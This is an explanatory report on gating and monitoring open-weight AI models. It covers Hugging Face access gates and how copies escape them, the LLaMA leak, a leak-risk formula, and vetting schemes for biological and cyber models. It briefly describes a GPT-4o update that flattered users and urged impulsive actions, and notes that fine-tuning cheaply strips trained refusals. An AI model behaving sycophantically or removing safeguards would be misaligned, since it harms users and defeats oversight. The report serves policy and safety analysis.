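# Access gating and usage monitoring for open AI models

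## What a developer can no longer see once weights are published

AI developers use access gating and usage monitoring to try to keep some control over, and knowledge of, models they have released for download. These measures apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters users can copy and run on their own hardware, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. ("Open source" has a stricter definition, which many open-weight models do not meet.) Gating sets conditions on the download, such as logging in, filling out a form, accepting terms, and sometimes passing a check on who is asking. Monitoring is trying to find out afterwards where the model went and what people did with it. Both are substitutes for abilities the developer loses by publishing the weights. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can log every request and switch the model off.

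### What weights are and where they run

*How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) defines weights as the numeric values that specify how a model transforms an input into an output. Training sets these values, which are then stored in ordinary files. The larger of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion weights and uses about 5.1 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes.

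A user downloads a model by copying its weight files from a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, then loads them into memory with a program such as llama.cpp or vLLM. The program converts the user's text into numbers, uses the weights to calculate a result, and converts that result back into text, one token at a time. OpenAI's help page describes a variant of gpt-oss-120b, with the same architecture, that fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Once the files are on the machine, the model can run without a network connection.

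With hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the developer or another company runs. The user sends text to those servers and receives only the answer.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three places where people run published weights: their own machines, rented general-purpose cloud computing, and companies such as Together that specialise in serving models. By default, the original developer observes nothing in any of them. A specialist host knows which models its customers are using, so the developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with it, but there is no host to make that arrangement with when people run the weights on their own machines.

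### One harmful request, two routes

Suppose that someone asks a model for step-by-step help in growing a dangerous pathogen.

On a hosted service, each request comes from an account, so the company can link it to a customer and to that customer's other requests. Software then screens the request. OpenAI (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, alongside human reviewers. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the company sorts requests from applications built on GPT-5 by level of risk. A customer organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error instead of an answer, and a warning by email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. OpenAI also revokes access when it detects people using its tools to plan violence.

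Users can still evade these safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that hosted models are vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a model's refusals). A patient user can also spread requests over several accounts. But each attempt leaves a record with the model's host, which can act on it.

When a user types a harmful request into a downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120b running on their own computer, OpenAI does not see it. The model may still refuse, because OpenAI trained it to decline such requests and that training is part of the weights. But OpenAI does not learn of the refusal, and the user can keep trying without receiving a warning. If the model was published with a separate filter, the user can leave it off. Removing the trained refusals takes more work, but not much. Casper and colleagues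 found that when outside testers attack even the best tamper-resistant models, they withstand only several hundred steps of further training on harmful examples. Resisting thousands of steps might not help much, since an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

OpenAI states that it does not receive or process data that people send to self-hosted gpt-oss models, unless they choose to share it or use one of its managed hosting partners. It has a web form for reporting content that breaks its policies. That form is the only ordinary way OpenAI could learn of the pathogen request, and the only person who knows about the request has no reason to fill it in.

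### Observation, revocation and repair

The developer has lost three separate abilities here, and the measures available for getting them back differ.

Once weights are published, the developer cannot see what people do with the copies they run themselves. Without logs, it misses failures in legitimate use and uses it never planned for, as well as crime. Kapoor and colleagues count the missing feedback among the reasons why open models may be harder to improve over time. Researchers outside the company cannot see this use either, and the public evidence is mostly download counts. Casper and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b at over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone, but downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because a company may serve thousands of people from one copy, while an automated system may fetch the same files every night. The privacy attracts some users,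 such as hospitals, which can run the model on patient records without sending them to anybody.

A hosted service can revoke a user's access by closing their account. The developer of an open-weight model can ask a hosting platform to take the files down. Removal stops new downloads from that platform, but every existing copy keeps working. People who have copies can also pass them on, using peer-to-peer sharing if no platform will host them. The gpt-oss licence, for example, permits redistribution.

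Repair means correcting a fault in copies already in use. The difficulty is reaching users, who may be willing to install a correction. A developer can publish corrected weights, but each holder has to hear about them and decide to install them. Derivatives (models that others have made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing the original) may carry the fault until their makers rebuild them. According to Casper and colleagues, open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, frequently across jurisdictions, which also makes it hard to determine who is responsible for a harm. A gated download helps somewhat with repair because it gives the developer a list of addresses to write to.

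OpenAI exercised all three abilities within about five days in April 2025, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the next two days, its staff monitored usage, user feedback and internal signals. By Sunday they could see that the model was flattering users, endorsing their doubts and anger, and urging impulsive actions. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation, which softened the behaviour for everyone at once. On Monday they began returning all users to the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

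What happened before the launch matters as much for open models. OpenAI had tested the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched anyway. It had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, so the fault was discovered after release, when OpenAI could still do something about it. Casper and colleagues credit outside evaluation with the discovery, whereas OpenAI stresses its own monitoring and user feedback.

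OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could then fine-tune the models to bypass refusals, and that the company could neither add protections nor withdraw access. Before release, OpenAI therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b itself for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability. Existing open models already performed nearly as well on most of the biological evaluations. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release.

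OpenAI's fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss are a sensible precaution, but they are a forecast rather than a correction like the GPT-4o rollback. The result holds for the two areas OpenAI chose and the fine-tuning methods it had in 2025, and the weights will still be available when those methods improve. The comparison is imperfect because the GPT-4o update had a known fault, while the worry about gpt-oss is what OpenAI could do if a serious fault were found.

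How much harm these losses cause is contested. Kapoor and colleagues argue for judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning how much they add to what a wrongdoer could already do with closed models or a web search. In early 2024, they reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that most did not measure marginal risk. Models have become much stronger since then. The evidence of harm is already clear for synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it. They also cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by only six to twelve months, while the makers of closed models say that their systems are approaching critical thresholds.

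### Where a gated download sits

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the generative systems announced between 2018 and 2022 on a six-level scale from closed to open. At the first level, nobody outside the organisation can use the system. The next four levels are staged release, in which access widens in steps; hosted access through a website or app; access through a programming interface, which lets customers build the model into their own software; and downloadable weights. At the sixth level, everything is public, including the training data.

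Solaiman treats gating as a separate choice rather than a level on this scale. A developer can add it to any of the hosted, interface or downloadable levels, and only the fully open level rules it out by definition. A gate on a server controls every use, because the developer can later revoke a user's access, while a gate on a download controls only the download itself. Solaiman calls gating of downloadable systems "unreliable as a technical mechanism", because approved users can share their credentials or screens, or send the files to a colleague, and the developer cannot fully monitor any of this. She still thinks the gate has some value as a barrier to sharing.

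Brammer, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, built on Solaiman's scale. Brammer's version runs from 0 to 6 and puts gated download at level 4 and ungated download at level 5. Separating the two seems better for present purposes, because a developer at level 4 at least has a record of who first downloaded the model, while one at level 5 may not. The developer cannot see users' prompts at either level.

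### "Usage monitoring" and what it leaves out

*The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 250 tools for building AI models responsibly and is aimed at small and medium-sized developers. It uses the term "usage monitoring" to cover gated access, guidance on appropriate use, watermarks in a model's outputs, and adverse-event reporting, a practice borrowed from medicine in which people send structured accounts of harm to a body that collects them.

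The label "monitoring" is misleading here because none of the four measures lets a developer watch the model in use, as monitoring does on a hosted service. A gate records who acquired a model, and guidance only passes information from developer to user. A watermark can help show that a text or image came from a model, but only if somebody finds it and checks. Reporting depends on a person noticing harm and writing in about it. The reporting measure also looks weak. Longpre and colleagues footnote PhotoDNA as an example, a Microsoft tool for recognising known images of child sexual abuse, which is useful to platforms but is hardly a channel for reporting what a model did.

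The reviewers knew of no robust watermark for language-model text, and only limited ones for images. They doubted that fingerprints, the properties that identify a copied model, would survive a determined attempt to remove them. Their larger worry was that developers would put too much trust in a weak watermark and might accuse the wrong person because of a false positive. They also left open whether individuals have a right to produce content that nobody can trace to them. They suggested that developers consider all of these measures before a release, while accepting that in some cases none will help.

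*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March as NIST AI 800-4 by the US government's standards body, collects the problems that practitioners meet when they monitor AI systems after release. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 participants. The report still lists "capturing downstream effects of open-weight models" as a barrier, its term for a known obstacle as opposed to a neglected subject. One participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Another complained that people fine-tune models to generate child sexual abuse material and that many organisations are not monitoring for it.

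Rao and colleagues set out to catalogue difficulties, so they offer no method for overcoming the barrier. They covered only the monitoring of an AI system and its immediate components, and left out how models spread, which is a large part of what a developer would want to know about open weights. The evidence is also older than the cover date suggests, since the workshops took place in April and May 2025 and the literature search ended that June.

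In the meantime, developers have partial measures, each suited to a narrower question than what their model is being used for.

| Measure | Question it can answer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Gated download, with or without vetting | Who took the model? | Who received a copy from them |
| Model card and acceptable use policy | What were users told? | Whether they read it or complied |
| Staged release | What went wrong among early users? | What later users will do with the weights |
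| Fingerprints and watermarks | Where did copies and outputs go? | Anything nobody finds and tests |
| Flaw and adverse-event reports | What went wrong after release? | Harm that nobody notices or reports |

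## How a gated download works and how copies escape it

Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository, which is a folder of files with a public page. Anyone who publishes a model can turn on a gate, which is off by default. Visitors can still see a gated model's page, but the server sends the model files only to accounts with approved access.

### From request to download

According to Hugging Face's *Gated models* documentation, a user must log in and open the model's page in a browser to request access, which scripts cannot do. A form there asks them to share their username and email address with the model's author. At this stage, the gate enforces only that every request comes from an account.

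Authors can add their own questions, using text boxes, checkboxes, menus and a list of countries. In the documentation's sample form, the user enters a company, a country and an intended use, and ticks a box promising non-commercial use. The gate does not check whether any of this is true.

By default, approval is automatic, and users get the files as soon as they share their details. An author who wants to choose among applicants has to switch to manual approval, which keeps each request pending until the author accepts or rejects it. Developers can also collect applications elsewhere and use a script to send their decisions to the gate. Meta, for instance, at first took requests for its Llama 2 model on its own website. Someone who applies in both places can get different decisions. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user described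 getting the model from Meta's site after being turned down on Hugging Face.

Only individuals can be granted access, so ten engineers at one company need ten approvals. This gives the model's author a list of people instead of a single company name, but the first engineer approved can still put the files on a shared server. Members of the organisation that published the model normally skip the gate. Hugging Face now lets the organisation apply the gate to its members too, except for its administrators.

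Paying organisations can also put several models behind one gate. According to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, one approved request then gives a user access to every model in the collection, including any added later. This means fewer requests to submit and review, but someone approved for a small model this year may automatically have permission to download a much more capable one next year.

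The gate takes effect when a user tries to download the files. In a browser, being logged in is enough to identify the account. A script has to send a token, a string of characters that identifies the account to the server. If the account lacks approval, the server refuses the download. A rejected applicant for Llama 3.2 posted the resulting "403" error in the thread *Hugging Face Gated Community*. Anyone who has the token can use it, because it identifies an account rather than a person.

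The token is not needed after the download finishes. The cloud company Exoscale runs models for its customers, and its *Import Gated Models* explains that the company needs a customer's token only when it first imports a model. After that, it uses its own stored copy.

Authors can download a report of all access requests. Each entry gives the user's name, username and email address, the status of the request, and when they made it. Hugging Face has since added the date of the decision. The report shows who was allowed to download the model but not who did, so an approved user who never downloaded it looks the same as one who copied the weights to many machines.

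The author can withdraw access at any time and without notice. There are three ways to do it:

- Rejecting a user blocks them from the files and from asking again.
- Cancelling an approval puts the request back in the pending list.
- Resetting a request, a newer option, ends the user's access, sends them an email, and makes them accept the terms again before they can reapply. This could be useful when the terms have changed.

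Rejected applicants can't submit a second request, so they have to appeal elsewhere. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a rejected user named hallowheart gave a university affiliation and a research purpose, and asked Meta to reopen a request for one of its SAM 3 models.

All three kinds of withdrawal stop future downloads through that account but leave existing copies working, just as taking a model off the platform does. A service like Exoscale would keep running its stored copy. Withdrawal can even leave a user with a faulty version, because the blocked user cannot download corrected weights that the author later uploads to the same repository.

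Authors can also block users in the European Union, an option meant for models whose licences prohibit distribution there. Hugging Face locates users by their IP addresses, so a user can avoid the block with a virtual private network that routes the request through a country outside the EU.

### Who uses gates, and for what

The most detailed count of gated models comes from medicine. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, Abioye and colleagues, 2025), a survey since extended to September 2026, examined 45 models built for healthcare or widely used as a base for healthcare models. It found gates on 19 of them, more often on those with stricter licences.

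| Licence on the weights | Models | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Standard open-source licence (Apache 2.0 or MIT) | 16 | 1 |
| Bespoke terms of use | 8 | 7 |
| Community licence with restrictions on use | 6 | 4 |
| Non-commercial | 4 | 3 |
| Non-commercial, no adapted versions | 4 | 4 |
| None declared | 6 | 0 |
| Weights withheld | 1 | 0 |

The only gated model in the first row is Prov-GigaPath, which analyses pathology slides. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, but its access form limits users to research. A hospital that checked only the licence would miss this restriction. Merlin, a medical model that handles images and text, has a similarly permissive MIT licence and no gate. Alkaeed and colleagues conclude that only 15 of the 45 models are both ungated and under a standard open-source licence, although papers often call such models open source.

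A developer may also want a gate simply to record consent. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) explains that its models have an Apache 2.0 licence and a gate that records each user's assent to an acceptable use policy. The developer can then show that a user clicked to accept the policy, though whether it binds the user is a separate legal question.

Medicine is probably not typical, since its developers have to consider patient data and clinical risk. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) looked beyond medicine in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, using Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. For details such as gating, they examined the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 in all, which made up about half of all downloads. Gated models accounted for roughly 3.6% of downloads in 2025, up from practically none before 2023. But models that only ask users to accept conditions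 fell from 3.3% of downloads in 2024 to 2.4% in 2025, while those that also ask for information grew to 1.2%.

A share of downloads is a poor measure of how many models have gates, because gating deters automated downloads and the figure omits people who take an ungated copy of a gated model.

Counts of gated repositories are harder to find, and two studies that checked for gating give no usable figure for the platform as a whole. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found gates on 2 of 1,034 repositories, but all 1,034 dated from before September 2022, when gating was rare. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started from all 2,669,509 public model repositories on the platform on 28 February 2026. They narrowed these to 66,909 and then tried to exclude gated ones, but this filter removed nothing. Gated Llama models are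 among the best known on the platform, so either an earlier filter had dropped the gated repositories or the check failed to detect them.

### The LLaMA leak

In the best-known failure of a gated download, Meta ran the gate itself. On 24 February 2023 the company announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) invited applications from academic researchers, people affiliated with government, civil society and academic organisations, and industrial research laboratories. Meta would decide case by case, and the licence allowed only non-commercial use. Successful applicants received a download link.

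Within days somebody had posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of the files to one another without a central server. The developer shawwn gave the fullest account of what followed in an interview on 6 March. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so shawwn looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working link to Meta's server. The leaker had apparently included their personal download link by accident. shawwn was trying out the model within about half an hour and publicized the link.

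Meta shut the link off within two hours. It took shawwn another 90 minutes to put a full copy on a storage service that does not charge for outgoing data and point a download script at it. More than 140,000 people saw the announcement, and shawwn assumed that thousands of them had downloaded the model. Closing the link stopped downloads from Meta's server, but by then enough copies existed elsewhere that it made little difference.

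The accidental link may have exposed the leaker. shawwn thought Meta could match it to one of the links it had sent to approved users. This was a reasonable guess about Meta's records. A gate that fails to prevent a leak may still help trace it if the leaker is careless.

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but stood by its release strategy. Fortune (2023) reported on 8 March that the company would continue its open research.

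Meta also tried to have the copies removed. On Hugging Face, osanseviero announced in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta had asked for a page to be removed as an unauthorised distribution. On GitHub, a code-sharing site, Meta (2023) filed a copyright notice dated 20 March against shawwn's download script. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories because Meta alleged that most of the copies of the script also infringed its rights. The script had been public for at least two weeks by then. A notice to GitHub also could not stop the torrent, which users' computers were sharing directly with each other.

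In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They called the leak predictable and asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered giving them hosted access instead.

In July 2023, Meta released its next model, Llama 2, free of charge for commercial use as well as research. It cited the "huge demand" for the first model, which had drawn more than 100,000 access requests. Users still had to apply for Llama 2, but the gate was no longer meant to keep the model among researchers. Because it was open to ordinary businesses, it could hardly keep the weights scarce, though it could still record who accepted the terms.

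### Copies without a gate

The licence determines whether someone may lawfully publish an ungated copy. Meta released the first LLaMA only to approved researchers and stated in its GitHub notice that nobody could distribute it without express written permission. Meta therefore considered uploading it to another site copyright infringement, and could ask hosting platforms to remove it.

The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences allow anyone to redistribute a model if they keep the required notices. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) also allows redistribution under its own terms. Someone who uploads the files to Hugging Face creates a new repository, which is ungated unless they turn gating on. Anyone who downloads from it bypasses the original developer's form, so the developer doesn't get their email address. If the uploader followed the licence, the developer also has no copyright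 claim against the copy.

Users recommend these copies to one another. In the thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, one user advised another, who had waited a long time for access to several Llama models, to look for an ungated version, such as those uploaded by unsloth, an organisation that republishes popular models. Slow approval therefore mostly delays people who prefer the official copy or have not heard of the others.

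Most re-uploads are not meant to evade gates. Many people cannot run a large model in its original form, so others compress it or convert it for particular software. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that do this, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025. A compressed version of Llama 3.2 was among the ten most downloaded models created that year. The people who make these versions decide whether to add a gate.

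Copies and derivatives of a model can lose the conditions attached to the original. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model, and its derivative MedReason-8B are both fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3.1. Alkaeed and colleagues point out that both carry an Apache 2.0 licence, even though the Llama licence places extra terms on redistribution. Neither is gated, so somebody who downloads MedReason never sees Meta's form and may not realise that Meta's terms apply. The research-only condition on Prov-GigaPath looks even easier to lose, because it appears only in the access form and a copy passed on under Apache 2.0 would not include it.

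### How leak risk grows with the number of users

For a developer that does want to keep the weights within an approved group, the size of the group matters a great deal. Suppose that each approved user passes the file on without permission with probability *p*. Each then keeps it private with probability 1 − *p*. If the users act independently, the probability that all *n* of them keep it private is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one leak is

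1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table gives the result for two values of *p*. Both are illustrations rather than estimates.

| Approved users | One user in 10,000 leaks | One user in 100,000 leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 39% |

When *p* is small, the chance of at least one leak depends almost entirely on *n* times *p*, the expected number of leakers. With 50,000 users and *p* at one in 10,000, the developer should expect five leakers. To reduce the chance of a leak from that group to 5%, the developer would need *p* to be about one in a million, and no application form seems likely to select users that well.

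The formula treats users' leaks as independent, but many share causes. If a laboratory keeps the weights on one server, a single break-in exposes the copies of everyone who works there. A public quarrel with the developer could give thousands of users the same reason to leak. For a given average *p*, shared causes make at least one leak less likely than the formula suggests, because they bunch leaks together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no user has any motive to leak and a 50% chance that each user leaks with probability 0.0002. The average is still one in 10,000, but the risk of at least one leak among 50,000 users falls from 99% to about 50%. Among 100 users it stays at about 1%. For a developer with a large group, the 99% figure may therefore be too high, but a 50% chance of losing control of the weights is still a serious risk.

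Using the same *p* for everybody causes an error in the other direction. If 99 users would never leak and one has a 50% chance of leaking, the risk is 50%, but putting their average into the formula gives only 39%. The value of *p* probably also changes as the group grows, since the first hundred users may be researchers the developer knows, while the next 50,000 are mostly strangers. *p* also depends on the period, because somebody who keeps a file for three years has more opportunities to lose it than somebody who deletes it after a week.

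The speed of the LLaMA leak suggests that an estimate of one leaker per 10,000 approved users may be optimistic for a model that many people want. At that rate, even 1,000 approvals would have carried only about a 10% risk of a leak. One case cannot establish the true rate, however, and the number of people Meta had approved by then is not public.

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, warn that as more people gain access to a model, leaks become more likely and harder to trace. They add that making users sign terms before downloading does little in practice to prevent unauthorised distribution.

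All of this assumes that the licence forbids passing the file on. If the licence permits redistribution, users have no reason to hide that they are sharing the file, and some will re-upload the model because a compressed version is useful. If one approved user in a hundred does so, an ungated copy is more than 99% likely after 500 approvals.

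## Deciding who may download: identity, affiliation and purpose

If each approved user makes a leak more likely, a developer who wants to contain a model has to choose users carefully. This requires vetting, which means checking applicants' identity, affiliation and purpose before giving them access. Banks run similar checks, known as know-your-customer. Vetting relies on credentials, which vary considerably in what they prove.

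### What each credential proves

The easiest thing to verify is that somebody controls an account. A password or an emailed link is enough, but people can open several accounts, lend one to a friend or lose one to a thief. Some companies now ask for more. For example, individuals who want OpenAI's models to refuse fewer security requests must register a physical key, a small device holding a secret that cannot be copied off it. OpenAI does not accept passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager. Users have to buy the key, and anyone who loses all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may lose the account permanently. The key makes an account much harder to steal, though the owner can still give the key to somebody else.

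Legal identity takes more work to check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that applicants need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic refuses photocopies, digital IDs and student cards. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. The main drawback for applicants is the loss of privacy, and people without a current document cannot pass. An impostor would need a good forgery, but a malicious person with a clean record can use their own passport, and a group can put forward an unknown member. A verified name is most useful for checking against sanctions lists and for finding the person later.

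The usual evidence of affiliation is an email address at an institution's domain. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) notes that GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes, requires one. Most academics can easily provide one. But it shows only that the applicant can read mail at that address, so a former student whose account still works or a thief with a stolen password would also pass. Asking the institution to confirm the applicant's affiliation is more reliable, but someone there has to spend time on it.

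A training certificate is harder to fake if its issuer keeps a public directory. Anthropic, which vets people who use its models for security work through its *Cyber Verification Program*, prefers evidence it can look up independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Facilities are harder to verify from a distance. Anthropic asks some organisations to attest that they run background checks and use only devices they control. It can enforce a few requirements on its own servers, such as how long a software access key stays valid, but it largely has to trust the organisation about background checks. A firm could also apply using its best-qualified employees' qualifications and then let others use the access.

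An applicant needs only one sentence to state a purpose. Reviewers can turn down an implausible one, but a competent liar will write something plausible. On a hosted service, the company can compare the stated purpose with what the user does afterwards. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) gives the example of two users whose requests to a protein-design model produce sequences resembling viral proteins. The sequences fit the declared purpose of the first user, who is developing influenza vaccines, so a reviewer would let the work continue. The second user claimed to be analysing mitochondrial genomes, and this mismatch would lead to a closer review. The developer can't make this comparison when users run the weights themselves. The stated purpose is therefore probably the weakest credential for a gated download, although a false one may help the developer show later that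 the user broke the terms.

### Forms that lead to a download

Meta's access rules for its Llama models are among the more permissive. Applicants describe themselves on a form, and once Meta allowed commercial use, it had much less reason to verify that they were researchers.

Google DeepMind asks for more before it releases the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. At first, scientists could use the model only through a web server that limited the number and type of predictions. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* reports that the company wanted to balance research access against its commercial interests, because its spin-off Isomorphic Labs uses the model to discover drugs. After scientists complained that the restrictions undermined reproducibility, the company released the code and weights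 for non-commercial use (The Decoder, *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*, 2024).

On Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form, applicants give:

- their name and country
- an organisational email address and a Google account
- the name, country and website of a non-commercial organisation they belong to

If the organisation has no website, the applicant can link to another public page that confirms it exists, such as a LinkedIn page. Anthropic usually finds this sort of evidence inadequate. Google DeepMind aims to reply within two to three business days and grants access at its sole discretion.

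These questions seem better suited to keeping out drug companies than people with dangerous projects. Boston University's step-by-step instructions for its researchers include no step where the applicant must describe an experiment or show biosafety training. A determined person could invent a small institute, though Google DeepMind may make checks that it does not describe. It also puts a unique identifier in each weights file, tied to the form submission, and may keep applicants' records even after they delete their Google accounts. This gives it some chance of tracing a leaked copy.

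Universities have handled the same form differently. At Boston University, every user of the shared computing cluster must request and use a personal copy, and replies take from a few hours to a few days. Staff whose university email runs on Outlook must enter a Gmail address in the Google account field, because Google DeepMind rejects requests that give their work address there, even if the applicant is a legitimate scientist. The University of York's *AlphaFold 3* page directs researchers to the university's own form, which should automatically add them to the group of approved users on its cluster within 24 hours. York's arrangement is quicker, but it moves the decision from Google DeepMind to the university. If all those users share one copy, Google DeepMind could presumably use its identifier to trace it only to York, not to an individual user.

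Google applies similar discretion to AlphaGenome, a model for interpreting DNA. Its *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* define the weights as those it makes available to organisations "at its sole discretion". Carter and Butchello note that Evolutionary Scale offers its protein model ESM3 through a programming interface and openly releases only a smaller version, for academic research.

### Controlled access to biological models and data

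Carter and Butchello's framework, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank, sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels. Developers would release only the lowest-risk tools fully and openly. Users of the rest would have to establish their legitimacy, with stricter criteria at higher levels. A developer that offers hosted access instead of a download can apply the criteria for a lower level, because it can still monitor use and keep its safeguards in place. A researcher who does not qualify to download the weights might therefore still be able to use the model.

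Gating a model's weights may not be enough. If the developer publishes the code and training data, a technically competent group with enough computing power can train an equivalent model. Cost may deter people from retraining an expensive model, but many biological models are small. Dangerous data can also extend the capabilities of an existing open-weight model. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes the concern that third parties will fine-tune models on data their developers had left out. Pannu, one of the researchers calling for controls on such data, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access but "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

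The life sciences offer precedents for this, such as the strict criteria that govern access to human genome data. Microsoft and the biosecurity organisation IBBIS have set up tiered access to data and tools from a study of DNA synthesis screening, the checks that manufacturers use to spot orders for dangerous sequences. The researchers thought some of the material could help people design sequences that get past those checks. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, plans to use tiered access to protect clinical and proprietary data as well as to prevent misuse.

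Feldman and colleagues would have research institutions do most of the vetting. A researcher applies through their university or company, which confirms their identity and role and vouches for the proposed use. The model's host keeps a list of institutions it trusts and may require more of them for riskier models, such as evidence of a biosafety committee. The host refuses anyone on US government sanctions lists or convicted under biological weapons laws. An independent researcher needs an institution to act as sponsor. If an institution repeatedly vouches for people who misuse a model, everyone there can lose access. Hosts share exclusion lists so that a banned user cannot move to another platform.

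The scheme's main attraction is that a university knows its own staff far better than a software company can. The threat of losing access gives the university a reason to be careful, but might also encourage it to refuse anyone unusual or keep quiet about misuse it discovers. Feldman and colleagues treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk, although the applicant may just not know anyone there. They expect little friction because biologists already seek approval for laboratory work and grants, but this is an argument by analogy and they have not tried the scheme.

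Feldman and colleagues designed their three layers of safeguards for hosted models. One layer screens the sequences a model produces and another looks for suspicious patterns of use over time, but neither works once someone downloads the model. That leaves only the third layer, in which institutions vouch for users. Feldman and colleagues warn that vouching is not a complete safeguard, because institutions cannot see enough of how people use a model.

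### Registration for hosted cyber models

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic built much more demanding schemes than any of the download forms, and neither gives approved users the weights. Both companies faced the problem that models that refuse to help attackers also obstruct defenders, because finding a weakness in software looks much the same whether the person intends to fix it or exploit it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates from the leading models.

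OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* announced two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general-purpose models for approved defenders, while Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan and a hardware key, and pass an identity check. Red is for organisations. OpenAI requires a separate approval for its newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber. Paying for a contract does not guarantee access, and approved users may not resell their access or build it into products for customers.

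Anthropic has three tiers of access. Individuals can get Defense Access for work such as analysing malicious software, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences and is limited to 75 users per organisation. A testing firm can qualify through a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide these applications within two weeks but is currently taking longer because of demand. Specialized Access covers systems such as power grids and is capped at 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier with the US government and sets no target date for a decision.

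| Scheme | What applicants have to show | What approval gives them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Their own description of themselves, and acceptance of the licence | Weights |
| AlphaFold 3 | Affiliation with a non-commercial organisation | Weights |
| Daybreak Blue (individuals) | Legal identity, age and a hardware key | Hosted access with fewer refusals |
| Daybreak Red | An organisation's credentials and intended security work | Hosted access, including cyber models |
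| Anthropic Defense Access | Legal or business identity, the work they do, basic account security | Hosted access with fewer refusals |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | The above, plus proof of professional testing and tighter security | Hosted access for authorised attacks |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | The above, plus authority to test critical systems | Hosted access for the riskiest testing |

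The schemes with the strictest checks are also those where a mistake is easiest to reverse. OpenAI once discovered a technical fault in its verification of individual Daybreak Blue users. It removed access from the affected accounts, apologised, and told people to apply again. If those people had downloaded weights, OpenAI could only have asked them to delete their copies. A developer that releases weights has to get each decision right the first time, yet AlphaFold 3 applicants face fewer questions than someone who wants to use Anthropic's model to analyse malware. This is not necessarily a mistake, because the difference partly reflects how dangerous each company thinks its models are.

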